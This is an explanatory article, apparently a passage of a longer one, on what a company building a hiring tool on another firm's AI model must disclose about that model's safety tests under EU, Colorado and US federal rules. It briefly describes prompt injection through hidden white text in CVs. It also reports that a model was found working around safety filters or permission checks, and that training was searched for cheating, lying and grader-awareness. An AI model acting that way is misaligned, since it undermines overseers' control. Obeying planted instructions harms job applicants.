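# Reporting another company's AI safety tests: what a firm that builds on a supplied model must disclose

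## Who supplies the model, who builds the product, and what each can see

Many companies that sell AI products did not train the AI inside them. They buy access to a general-purpose model, which another company has trained to handle almost any kind of text, and use it to build something narrower, such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. The model provider trains and supplies the model, and the product builder turns it into a product.

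Model providers test their models before release for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. The large ones usually publish a summary in a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. The product builder took no part in that testing and cannot repeat most of it. But customers and regulators ask the company whose name is on the product about safety, and some statutes require that company to answer. The product builder may therefore have to report on tests that the provider ran in private, and what it can responsibly report depends on how much it can see.

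### From the model to the job applicant

Hollin, an invented company with 40 employees, sells a CV-screening assistant to employers in Colorado and the European Union, which have both passed laws covering AI used in hiring. An employer uploads a job description and a batch of CVs. The assistant returns a score and a short summary for each applicant, and a recruiter then decides whom to interview. Hollin wrote the interface, the scoring rules and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each CV). It did not train the underlying model or retrain it on its own data. It buys access to the model through a host, a cloud company that resells models from several providers.

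Hollin's only contract for the model is with the host. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes this as a standard arrangement, in which the firm that builds the final system contracts with the cloud company and may have no contract with the model provider.

That makes five parties, and each sees something different. The model provider knows how it trained the model and where the model failed in testing, but may not know that anyone uses it to rank applicants. The host runs the model and knows its own customers, but did not train the model. Hollin sees its own prompt and code, each CV that goes in and each score that comes out. The employer sees scores and summaries, and later learns how well the people it hired perform. The applicant sees an invitation or a rejection.

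Each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each sees only the prompt it wrote. If the host places instructions ahead of Hollin's, Hollin may never find out.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a model's risks so often fails to reach the people who use it: companies keep the information confidential, nobody upstream has noticed the risk, or the risk arises only when components from different firms start working together. Better paperwork would help with confidentiality but would do little about a risk that nobody has noticed yet.

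The word "deployer" means different things in different laws and in the writing about them. In the EU AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its work, which for Hollin's product is the employer. Reed and colleagues use the word for the intermediate firm that adapts a model for a particular use, which would be Hollin. "Provider" is also ambiguous. The Act covers both providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems (systems in categories, such as hiring, that carry its heaviest duties), so the company that trained the model and Hollin are both providers.

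| Party | Term in the EU AI Act | Term in Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | provider (of a general-purpose model) | developer |
| Hollin | provider (of a high-risk system) | deployer |
| Employer | deployer | user |
| Applicant | affected person | recipient |

### What internal safety testing consists of

Internal safety tests are those a model provider runs on its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and gives a good idea of their range. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to vetted customers, with looser safeguards.

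Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Other tests measure behaviour. Testers send harmful requests, in single messages and in long conversations, and count the bad answers. They also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count the needless refusals. Other tests cover prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions for the model in a document it will read. This matters to Hollin because any applicant can hide such instructions in a CV as white text.

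Alignment testing checks whether a model deceives people, evades oversight or exceeds its instructions. Anthropic combined an automated audit with monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitoring found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar mix: regression tests (which retry attacks that got past earlier safeguards), new rounds of automated attacks, and a new suite of alignment evaluations.

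Hollin can send text to the released model and read what comes back. Much of this testing needs more than that.

Measuring the model's underlying ability requires versions that outsiders can't buy. Anthropic takes snapshots during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. In a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. If Hollin sent the same prompts to the version on sale, the model might well refuse them. Hollin would then learn something about the safeguards but not what the model could do without them.

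Hollin also needs the full test sets. Part of Anthropic's cybersecurity testing uses an internal suite, and OpenAI's automated attacks are internal too. Without the prompts and scoring rules, Hollin could write a similar test but could not compare its score with the provider's.

Some of the work is not a test of the finished model. Anthropic searched its training data for places where the model remarked on how a grader would judge it, or cheated or lied in a training exercise. That search requires the training records. Anthropic also analysed the model's internal workings, which requires the weights.

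A product builder can examine an open-weight model more closely, because anyone can download its weights. The builder can inspect the internals and try removing the safeguards. But the download seldom includes the training records, and Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the software around an open model can stay as opaque as before.

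### Three kinds of upstream information

It helps anyone writing or judging a disclosure to ask who could find out whether any given statement from a model provider is true.

The product builder can test some statements itself. The system card includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions that checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open. Hollin can run it on the model it buys. Hollin's score may differ from the published one even if the published score is accurate, because it accesses the model through a host and uses its own system prompt. A prompt can make a meaningful difference. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a product builder that writes a different prompt should not assume it gets the same improvement.

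An outsider could confirm other statements, but only with access that the model provider controls. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low, and the independent evaluator METR tested the model and reported findings consistent with that. Outside evaluators may get model versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Hollin will not get such access, but it can report that METR did the work, which is stronger evidence than the provider's word alone. METR's agreement covers only one subject, though, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

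Only the model provider has the remaining information, such as the records underlying the training-data review. Anthropic published the review's conclusions, so Hollin can quote them, but no one outside Anthropic can check them without those records.

Whether information is published is therefore separate from whether anyone can check it. Schnurr sorts upstream information differently, by how widely a supplier can safely share it. General facts about a model's purpose and functions can go on a public website. Performance figures and test procedures may suit a confidential exchange between two firms. Schnurr suggests that the supplier might show internal procedures, data sourcing and security weaknesses only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Hollin can use this sorting to judge what it can hope to obtain, but how firmly it can repeat a statement depends partly on whether anyone can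 check it.

None of this information describes the finished product. Neumann and Singh imagine a company support chatbot to which an employee types that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the model writes a reply suited to a crisis. Ordinary stress ends up as a formal report. The model followed the instructions it received from the rest of the system, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, the bias and integrity evaluations in Anthropic's card cover political even-handedness, the question-answering benchmark and elections. Good results on all of them would not show whether Hollin's assistant scores two equally qualified applicants alike.

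### How far a firm can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with in turn, but it may know nothing past that. For Hollin, the host is one step away and the model provider is two. The companies that labelled the provider's training data are further off, and Hollin could probably not name them.

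A firm that puts a system to use may know who supplied the model but not how it was built or tested. Cobbe and colleagues write that such firms typically lack access to the model itself and often lack information about its specification, training, testing and validation. Providers, in turn, may not know what their customers use the model for. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of information, and in many cases no single firm has both.

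Hollin can ask the provider, but it has little leverage because it depends on the model for its whole product, while the provider has many customers and depends only slightly on each. Smaller customers get standard-form contracts in which the provider reserves the right to change or withdraw the service. Providers also update their models regularly, so what Hollin has learned may be out of date before it has the capacity to look again.

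Cobbe and colleagues therefore warned that the EU AI Act, then still a draft, might encourage downstream firms to pretend they can give assurances they can't, if it makes them answer for training and testing they never controlled. Hollin would be doing this if it copied a provider's test result into its own disclosure as though it had established the result itself.

Their paper is a conceptual analysis that builds on earlier work about cloud services and does not measure how much particular firms know. A 200-page system card extends the horizon for anyone who reads it, but only as far as the provider has chosen to disclose. Three years later, Schnurr still describes much the same obstacle, using the analysis of job applications as an example. A firm that builds a hiring tool from several suppliers' components may be unable to identify every supplier, let alone sign an agreement with each.

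People who have information may still not pass it on because they do not think that is their job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they tended to think that responsibility for dealing with it lay elsewhere in the supply chain.

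People's views of who was responsible for harm depended on their place in the supply chain. Those who built general tools saw harm as a general problem with no particular connection to their work; one compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had gone on to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain, who assembled translation demos from existing components, did not think it was his job to fix bias in the output. He believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a virtual-reality company, closer to the end user, was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the customers. He was also uneasy about having to build on a supplier's platform that he did not trust.

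The researchers interviewed twenty-seven people, found partly through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate today's trade in large language models. They do offer an explanation that does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Engineers learn to divide software into modules so that nobody has to understand the whole, and Widder and Nafus argue that this habit also teaches them to treat the consequences as belonging to another module. Hollin is near the end of the chain, where the engineers upstream expect someone to take responsibility.

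### How many firms depend on how few

Until recently there was little systematic evidence about how these chains fit together. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and searched month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs published between November 2022 and October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship that each document described. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations. They removed organisations that appeared only once or twice and applied other filters, which left a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

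The links cluster heavily. Among companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of all relationships. In the part of the network that concerns AI models, the share is about 85%. Cen and colleagues also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. It adds up the squares of every company's share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same HHI. It is 27.6 for AI models, in a group of 1,204, and 18.4 for computing hardware, in a group of 740.

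Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most connected organisations overall. Counting only the supply of goods and services, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 are within two steps downstream of Anthropic. A firm like Hollin, which gets its model through a host, is two steps from the model provider. ByteDance is one of the real cases in the data, having reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

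These figures count publicly reported relationships and don't directly measure revenue or market share. The search began with model providers, so coverage is best around them. The extraction seems sound. In a random sample of 50 relationships, 45 matched their source on every point, four had sources that the researchers could no longer check, and one had a wrong status. The claim that concentration is rising is less certain. Two of the three measures support it, but 1/HHI has also drifted upward, which indicates a more even spread.

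The data's largest omission is small firms at the bottom of the supply chain. A 40-person company with an ordinary cloud account and no press coverage would probably not appear, so the true number of firms that depend on each model provider must be much higher. One small customer among so many is poorly placed to ask for unpublished test results, but a provider that publishes a result can answer the same question for hundreds of product builders at once.

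## Does the law require the product builder to report the supplier's safety tests?

The law usually does not explicitly require a product builder to report a model provider's safety tests. Neither the EU AI Act nor Colorado's law on automated decisions does so, and the frontier-model laws in California and New York apply to the companies that train such models. But the EU and Colorado both require the builder to describe the risks and limitations of its own product. A weakness belongs in that description even if the builder knows about it only from the provider's test, which is then the evidence for it.

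### A procedure for finding the duty

What a firm must report depends on who wants the information and on the firm's role under the statute. Hollin, or anyone judging its disclosure, can work this out in four steps.

1. Establish who is asking: a regulator, a business customer or an affected person. If nobody is asking, check whether the firm must publish anything on its own initiative.
2. Find the firm's role in the statute that covers the request. Hollin is a provider in the EU and a developer in Colorado. The employer is a deployer in both.
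3. List what that role must report, and note the form. The firm may have to publish an item, supply it with the product, keep it in a file or hand it over on request.
4. Mark each item that the firm cannot complete without the model provider's tests. Only those items bring the tests into the disclosure.

The form matters because the law can require a firm to tell a regulator much more than it must tell anyone else. Hollin's technical file may fully explain why the firm chose its model and what could go wrong, but the AI Act gives customers no right to read the file.

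Many requests have no basis in statute. A large employer may ask Hollin in a questionnaire for the model's red-team results (the findings of testers who deliberately attacked the model). Neither the AI Act nor the Colorado statute entitles the employer to those results, but Hollin may have promised in a contract to answer such questions, or it may want the sale.

| Who wants it | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
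|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Hollin hands over its technical file on a reasoned request | Hollin keeps records for three years to show that it complied |
| Employer | Hollin supplies instructions for use | Hollin makes available its intended uses, known limitations and risks, training-data categories and instructions |
| Applicant | The employer says that it uses the system and, on request, explains the system's role in a decision | The employer gives notice beforehand and describes the system's role after a rejection; name, version and developer follow on request |
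| General public | Hollin registers the system in an EU database, with its instructions for use | Hollin owes nothing |

### The EU: describing a product with someone else's model inside

CV screening is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), which includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system can be exempt if it does only minor preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, and scoring applicants from their CVs is profiling. Hollin built the system and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider and has a provider's duties for the whole system, including the part it bought.

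Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Hollin has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them and test the system against criteria it set beforehand. The article has no special rule for components made by others. It covers any risk that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. Hollin therefore has to manage the risk that the model will follow instructions hidden in a CV, even though that risk originates in the model. It can't retrain the model to ignore them, but it can strip out white text before the model reads the file.

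Article 11 requires the provider to complete a technical file before the system goes on sale and then keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. Under point 2(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, the provider's account of how it developed the system must cover "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how it used, integrated or modified them. Hollin must therefore record that it uses another company's model and what it did with that model. Point 2(a) does not mention how the supplier tested the model.

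Annex IV also requires test reports on the high-risk system, dated and signed by the people responsible. Hollin can sign a report on a trial in which its assistant scored matched pairs of CVs, but not one on an experiment that a model provider ran on a version of the model Hollin has never had access to.

The requirement can also be read more strictly. The file has to demonstrate that the system complies, and Hollin's system is largely a prompt and some scoring rules added to a model. An authority could reasonably doubt that the file demonstrates compliance if it includes nothing about how the model itself was tested. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between provider and supplier on the information the provider needs, which suggests that legislators expected some of the supplier's information to reach the file.

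The wording of Annex IV favours the narrower reading, but in practice the two readings often produce the same file. Suppose Hollin writes in its risk assessment that the model rarely obeys instructions hidden in documents. If its only evidence is the model provider's system card, it has to cite the card, because otherwise the statement has no support. If Hollin ran the attack on its own product and recorded the result, the card is only useful background.

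Hollin has 40 employees, so it can probably use a shorter form, but it still has to cover every element of Annex IV. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets small and medium-sized firms supply those elements in a simplified manner, on a form that the European Commission has to draw up.

Few people will read the file, because providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance and no outside body has to inspect it before launch. Hollin keeps the file for ten years and hands it over if a national authority makes a reasoned request. If the model provider had built the hiring tool itself, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise the tool instead of a national authority.

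Under Article 13, the instructions for use that employers receive must state the system's purpose, the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Accuracy here means how well the assistant scores applicants, which a benchmark result for the model alone can't show. But if the system card reports that hidden instructions sometimes succeed, and Hollin's filter doesn't solve the problem, Hollin has to warn employers about it. The instructions also go into the public EU database when Hollin registers the system, so any test result that Hollin quotes in them will be published.

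Article 26 requires the employer to follow those instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer can do all this without obtaining the model provider's tests.

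### Becoming a provider by accident

A firm that thinks of itself as only a user can take on all of Hollin's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current rule in paragraph 1. A staffing agency that puts its own name on Hollin's assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although its contract with Hollin may divide the work differently. An employer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the assistant and the result is still high-risk. Replacing Hollin's scoring rules with its own could count as a substantial modification if Hollin had not planned for that change when it assessed the system.

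The easiest mistake is changing a system's purpose. An HR manager who instructs a general office chatbot to rank applicants may have turned it into a high-risk system. The employer would then need a risk management process and a technical file for a system it did not build, and the chatbot's maker might not have to help if it had clearly ruled out such use.

Changing the model itself raises a separate question, because the Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. Commission guidelines of July 2025 offer an indicative test based on computing power, which they measure in arithmetic operations. A firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if

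C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computing power the firm used for the modification and C_orig is what the original provider used for training.

Product builders often don't know C_orig and can't estimate it. In that case, the guidelines replace the right-hand side with a fixed threshold. The threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model is in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, which covers the most capable models, and one third of 10²³ otherwise. A builder that uses 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune a model (train it further on the builder's own examples) is about 33,000 times below the higher threshold and 330 times below the lower one.

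Hollin has only written a prompt, so its C_mod is zero. A firm that exceeded the threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model would have to document only its changes. With a systemic-risk model, it would also have to evaluate the modified model.

The compute test does not affect Hollin's duties for the assistant. A firm can be the provider of a high-risk system even if it has not modified the model.

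### When the EU duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product under EU safety legislation, such as a medical device.

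Hollin may have longer to comply. If a system was lawfully on the market before the start date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Hollin's assistant is already on sale, so it would qualify for this extra time. Hollin could lose it when another company updates the underlying model. The amending regulation does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change, so a cautious builder would assume that it can.

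### Colorado: a narrower law than the one it replaced

Much of the older guidance on Colorado describes the 2024 Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, which never took effect. The act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Colorado postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in April the US Department of Justice joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against the act. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

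The repeal removed the provision that came closest to requiring developers to disclose their testing. The 2024 Act would have required developers to give deployers documentation of how they had evaluated a system, before sale, for performance and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination. The new Act has no equivalent. A customer who still asks Hollin for its "Colorado evaluation documentation" is relying on a repealed law.

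The new Act covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision in one of several fields, including employment. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Act excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise information for human review. Hollin's summaries alone might qualify for that exclusion, but the Act covers the product because it also produces scores.

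Hollin's size does not exempt it from Colorado's Act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the Act has no exemption for businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, unlike California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day.

#### What the developer gives the employer

From 1 January Hollin must make the following available to each employer that uses the assistant:

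- a general statement of its intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used in training, to the extent known
- its known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- any other information the employer reasonably needs for its own notices to applicants.

Hollin must also notify employers of material updates within a reasonable time. A change to the model's parameters can count as a material update if Hollin knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to affect how the assistant performs its intended task.

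The list does not include safety tests, but it does include known limitations and known risks, which partly overlap with them. Once Hollin has read in a system card that hidden text can manipulate the model, that is a known risk, and Hollin has to tell employers about it if it carries over to the assistant. Hollin does not have to explain how the provider discovered the risk, although doing so may help an employer assess the warning.

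#### Whether the model provider is a developer too

Hollin is a developer because it sells a covered system. The Act also treats a company as a developer if it makes a component that it designs, markets, documents or contracts for use in such a system. It exempts a company whose component ends up in a covered system without that company's actual knowledge.

A model provider that sells a general-purpose model through a host and has never heard of Hollin would usually fall outside the definition of a developer. A provider that advertises its model for screening job applicants, and knows that Hollin uses it that way, would probably be a developer. The exemption gives model providers some reason not to ask what their customers are building. This is unfortunate because, as Cobbe and colleagues found, providers may already know little about how customers use their models.

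Even a model provider that counts as a developer may not have to give Hollin its documentation. Read literally, the Act requires developers to give documentation only to deployers, and Hollin is not a deployer but a firm between the model provider and the deployer.

#### The attorney general's rules

Draft rules of 11 August 2026 would fill part of that gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) define a "midstream developer" as a firm that builds someone else's covered system into its own covered product and supplies the product to others. If its customers configure the product further before using it, the firm must reasonably obtain the documentation that the upstream developer created under the Act and make it available downstream. In the draft's example, which closely resembles Hollin, a company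 builds an application on third-party language models and sells it to customers, who enter their own data. The company must obtain the documentation "to the extent possible".

This is the closest Colorado comes to a duty to pass on a supplier's information, but it covers only documentation that a developer creates under the Act, not system cards or test reports in general. A model provider that is not a developer has no reason to create such documentation, so Hollin might search properly and find nothing to pass on. The draft also places the developer's documentation in section 1704, which deals with the deployer's notices. This seems to be a mistake, because section 1702 is what requires the documentation.

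The August draft would also limit what Hollin could withhold from employers. A developer could withhold required information only if it was a trade secret or if state or federal law or other legal authority protected it, and would have to give the legal basis for withholding it. A promise of confidentiality to the host might not be enough by itself.

The department circulated an interim draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. EPIC, a privacy group, testified there and joined two other organisations in calling for stronger rules. Business groups argued for weaker ones. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the interim draft wrongly presumes that an employer knows where its vendors get personal data. The attorney general must adopt the final rules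 by 1 January 2027. According to the same comments, some rule numbers changed between the two drafts, so Hollin should search the final rules for "midstream developer" rather than for a rule number.

Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. Until 2030, a firm generally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

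#### What the applicant learns

Applicants learn even less about the model. The employer must give notice before it uses the system. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it, explain the applicant's rights to correct data and seek human review, and say how to request further details. The applicant can request the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

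On a natural reading, the name means the name of Hollin's assistant, and the developer means Hollin. An applicant could therefore complete the procedure without learning which model read her CV or how the model provider tested it.

The August draft is stricter about explanations. To comply, an employer would have to be able to explain accurately the principal reasons why the system influenced the outcome. Employers will look to Hollin for that explanation. The model provider's safety tests don't cover why the assistant gave a particular applicant 54 out of 100, so Hollin has to make its own scoring explainable.

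### Chatbot safety laws

Many product builders sell chatbots, although Hollin's product is not one. According to Davis Polk, Polis signed Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, House Bill 26-1263, on 29 May. The Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* summarises its requirements. Operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have protocols for suicide and self-harm. The summary lists no requirement for operators to report how the model provider tested the underlying model.

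The annual report that operators must send to the attorney general comes closest to requiring disclosure of the supplier's tests. It includes metrics on the "efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards". A refusal rate from a system card describes the model under the provider's test conditions, not the operator's service with its own system prompt and users. An operator that relies on the model's built-in refusals could use that rate to support its own measurements, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

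A builder that licenses its chatbot to another business may have the duty itself, rather than its customer, because the August draft rules define making a service publicly available broadly enough to include selling or licensing it to a third party.

California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, also focuses on the operator's service. From July 2027, operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. A builder that sells in other states should check whether each state's law requires it to measure the safeguards in its product, report tests of the model, or both.

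### Hollin's answer in each jurisdiction

Suppose that in early January 2027 a customer with offices in Munich and Denver asks whether the law obliges Hollin to report the model provider's safety tests. The final Colorado rules contain the midstream-developer provision in its August form. Hollin could reply as follows about Munich:

> The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. Hollin will be the provider of the assistant and you will be its deployer. The Act does not require Hollin to publish the model provider's safety tests or send them to you. Hollin will supply instructions for use that state how accurately the assistant scored applicants in Hollin's own tests and describe its known risks, including relevant ones that Hollin learned about from the model provider. Hollin will also keep a technical file that identifies the model, explains how the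 assistant uses it and cites the model provider's tests wherever Hollin's risk assessment relies on them. National authorities can request that file. The Act may allow Hollin more time because the assistant is already on the market, but Hollin does not plan to rely on this exemption, since a change of model could end it without much warning.

And about Denver:

> Senate Bill 26-189 does not require either of us to report the model provider's safety tests. The Act applies to decisions you make on or after 1 January 2027, and it treats Hollin as a developer and you as a deployer. We enclose the information Hollin must give you: the assistant's intended and inappropriate uses, the categories of training data known to Hollin, known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. If you reject an applicant who then asks about the system, you will need to give them the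 assistant's name and version number, Hollin's name as the developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the assistant used. State rules also require Hollin to seek any documentation that the model provider has prepared under the Act. Hollin has asked its host for this and will forward whatever it receives. The model provider may not have prepared any, because the Act may not treat it as a developer.

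## Extra rules for government contractors, health software and banks

Hollin's customer in Munich and Denver had no statutory right to the model provider's safety tests, but a US federal agency that wanted the same assistant would be required to request the system card. Rules or guidance for federal purchasing, health software and banking address supplied models more directly than the EU and Colorado laws do. The three sectors differ most in what happens when the model provider won't supply the information.

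### What federal agencies must request

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Contractors usually call it M-26-04. It implements a July 2025 executive order that requires the language models agencies buy to meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developer has not deliberately built partisan judgments into its answers.

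The memo covers language-model purchases that agencies have put out to tender or ordered since 11 December 2025, and it lapses after two years unless the office decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies should also add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Individual departments have issued their own instructions. The Department of Energy's instructions (2026) state that agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy language models.

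If a federal agency wants Hollin's assistant for its own recruitment, the memo applies, because agencies must request information about models even when they are inside other software, such as a hiring tool. They must always request four things: the acceptable use policy (the developer's rules on what customers may do with the model), a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. If the planned use calls for more assurance, an agency can ask for more, including test results.

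| What the agency may request | Always or optional | What Hollin can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | The model provider's published policy |
| Model, system or data card | Always | The model provider's published system card |
| Guidance for users | Always | Its own instructions and training material |
| A way to report bad outputs | Always | A contact address at Hollin |
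| Bias test results and methods | Optional | Published results for the model, and Hollin's own trial with matched CVs |
| Training done outside the United States | Optional | Whatever the model provider has stated |
| Controls added by a vendor that did not develop the model | Optional | Its system prompt, scoring rules and filter for hidden text |

The last row separates Hollin's work from the model provider's. Hollin can fully describe its own controls, but it can't say whether the host has added any.

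Under the memo, agencies should focus extra requests on matters directly relevant to the two principles and avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency will receive any results on biological weapons or evading oversight that the system card contains, but if the card omits those subjects, the memo gives the agency little basis for asking Hollin about them.

#### When the vendor did not train the model

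Many agencies buy models through resellers or as part of a larger product. The memo acknowledges that what these vendors can provide depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". Agencies should take this into account when they decide how to apply the requirements.

Agencies must still obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies. The memo doesn't cover what happens if a reseller asks for information and the developer refuses. An agency could decide that the published card is enough, or it could conclude that it can't tell whether the model complies and buy something else. Hollin should therefore find out before bidding which documents the agency considers essential. The agency can also use the disclosures to compare bids if it says so in the tender. An answer with little detail could then lose Hollin the contract even if it meets the minimum.

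Agencies should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that after the award they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A missing test report is not the same as such a refusal, but a firm still shouldn't sign a contract that makes a document material unless it already has the document or knows it can get it.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

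The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that many agencies share. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, went through two drafts in 2026, so anyone relying on commentary from before October should check which version it describes.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the contractor responsible for the compliance of any "service provider", defined as a company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the government contract. Hollin would have had to answer for the model provider, a company with which it has no contract. On request, it would also have had to hand over existing commercial documentation, such as system cards, methods of testing for bias, and known limitations. Because this covered only existing documentation, Hollin would not have had to commission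 new tests.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. The draft based a company's obligations on its role, such as developing a model or integrating it into a product. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties.

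GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, including criticism from industry. It released the final text at the end of September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, so GSA can use it as policy while formal rulemaking continues. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

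#### Which suppliers the final clause reaches

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model processes government data. It would cover Hollin's assistant, because the agency would upload job descriptions and CVs. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. But the clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data.

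If the host runs the model on its own servers, the host handles the data and the model provider may never see it. The provider would then seem to fall outside that definition, even though it ran the safety tests. Nvidia had argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule is sensible for protecting data, but it works less well for test results, which stay with the company that trained the model wherever the data goes.

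Hollin remains responsible for complying with the clause. It must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and it can use their written attestations and records of its own checks to demonstrate compliance. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms between Hollin and the government, including click-through terms. Hollin can't renegotiate its standard-form agreement with the host, so it could easily promise the government more than the host has promised Hollin.

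#### What Hollin would have to report

The final clause leaves out most of the earlier language on the two principles. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) notes that contractors must still provide related documentation and testing methods on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was.

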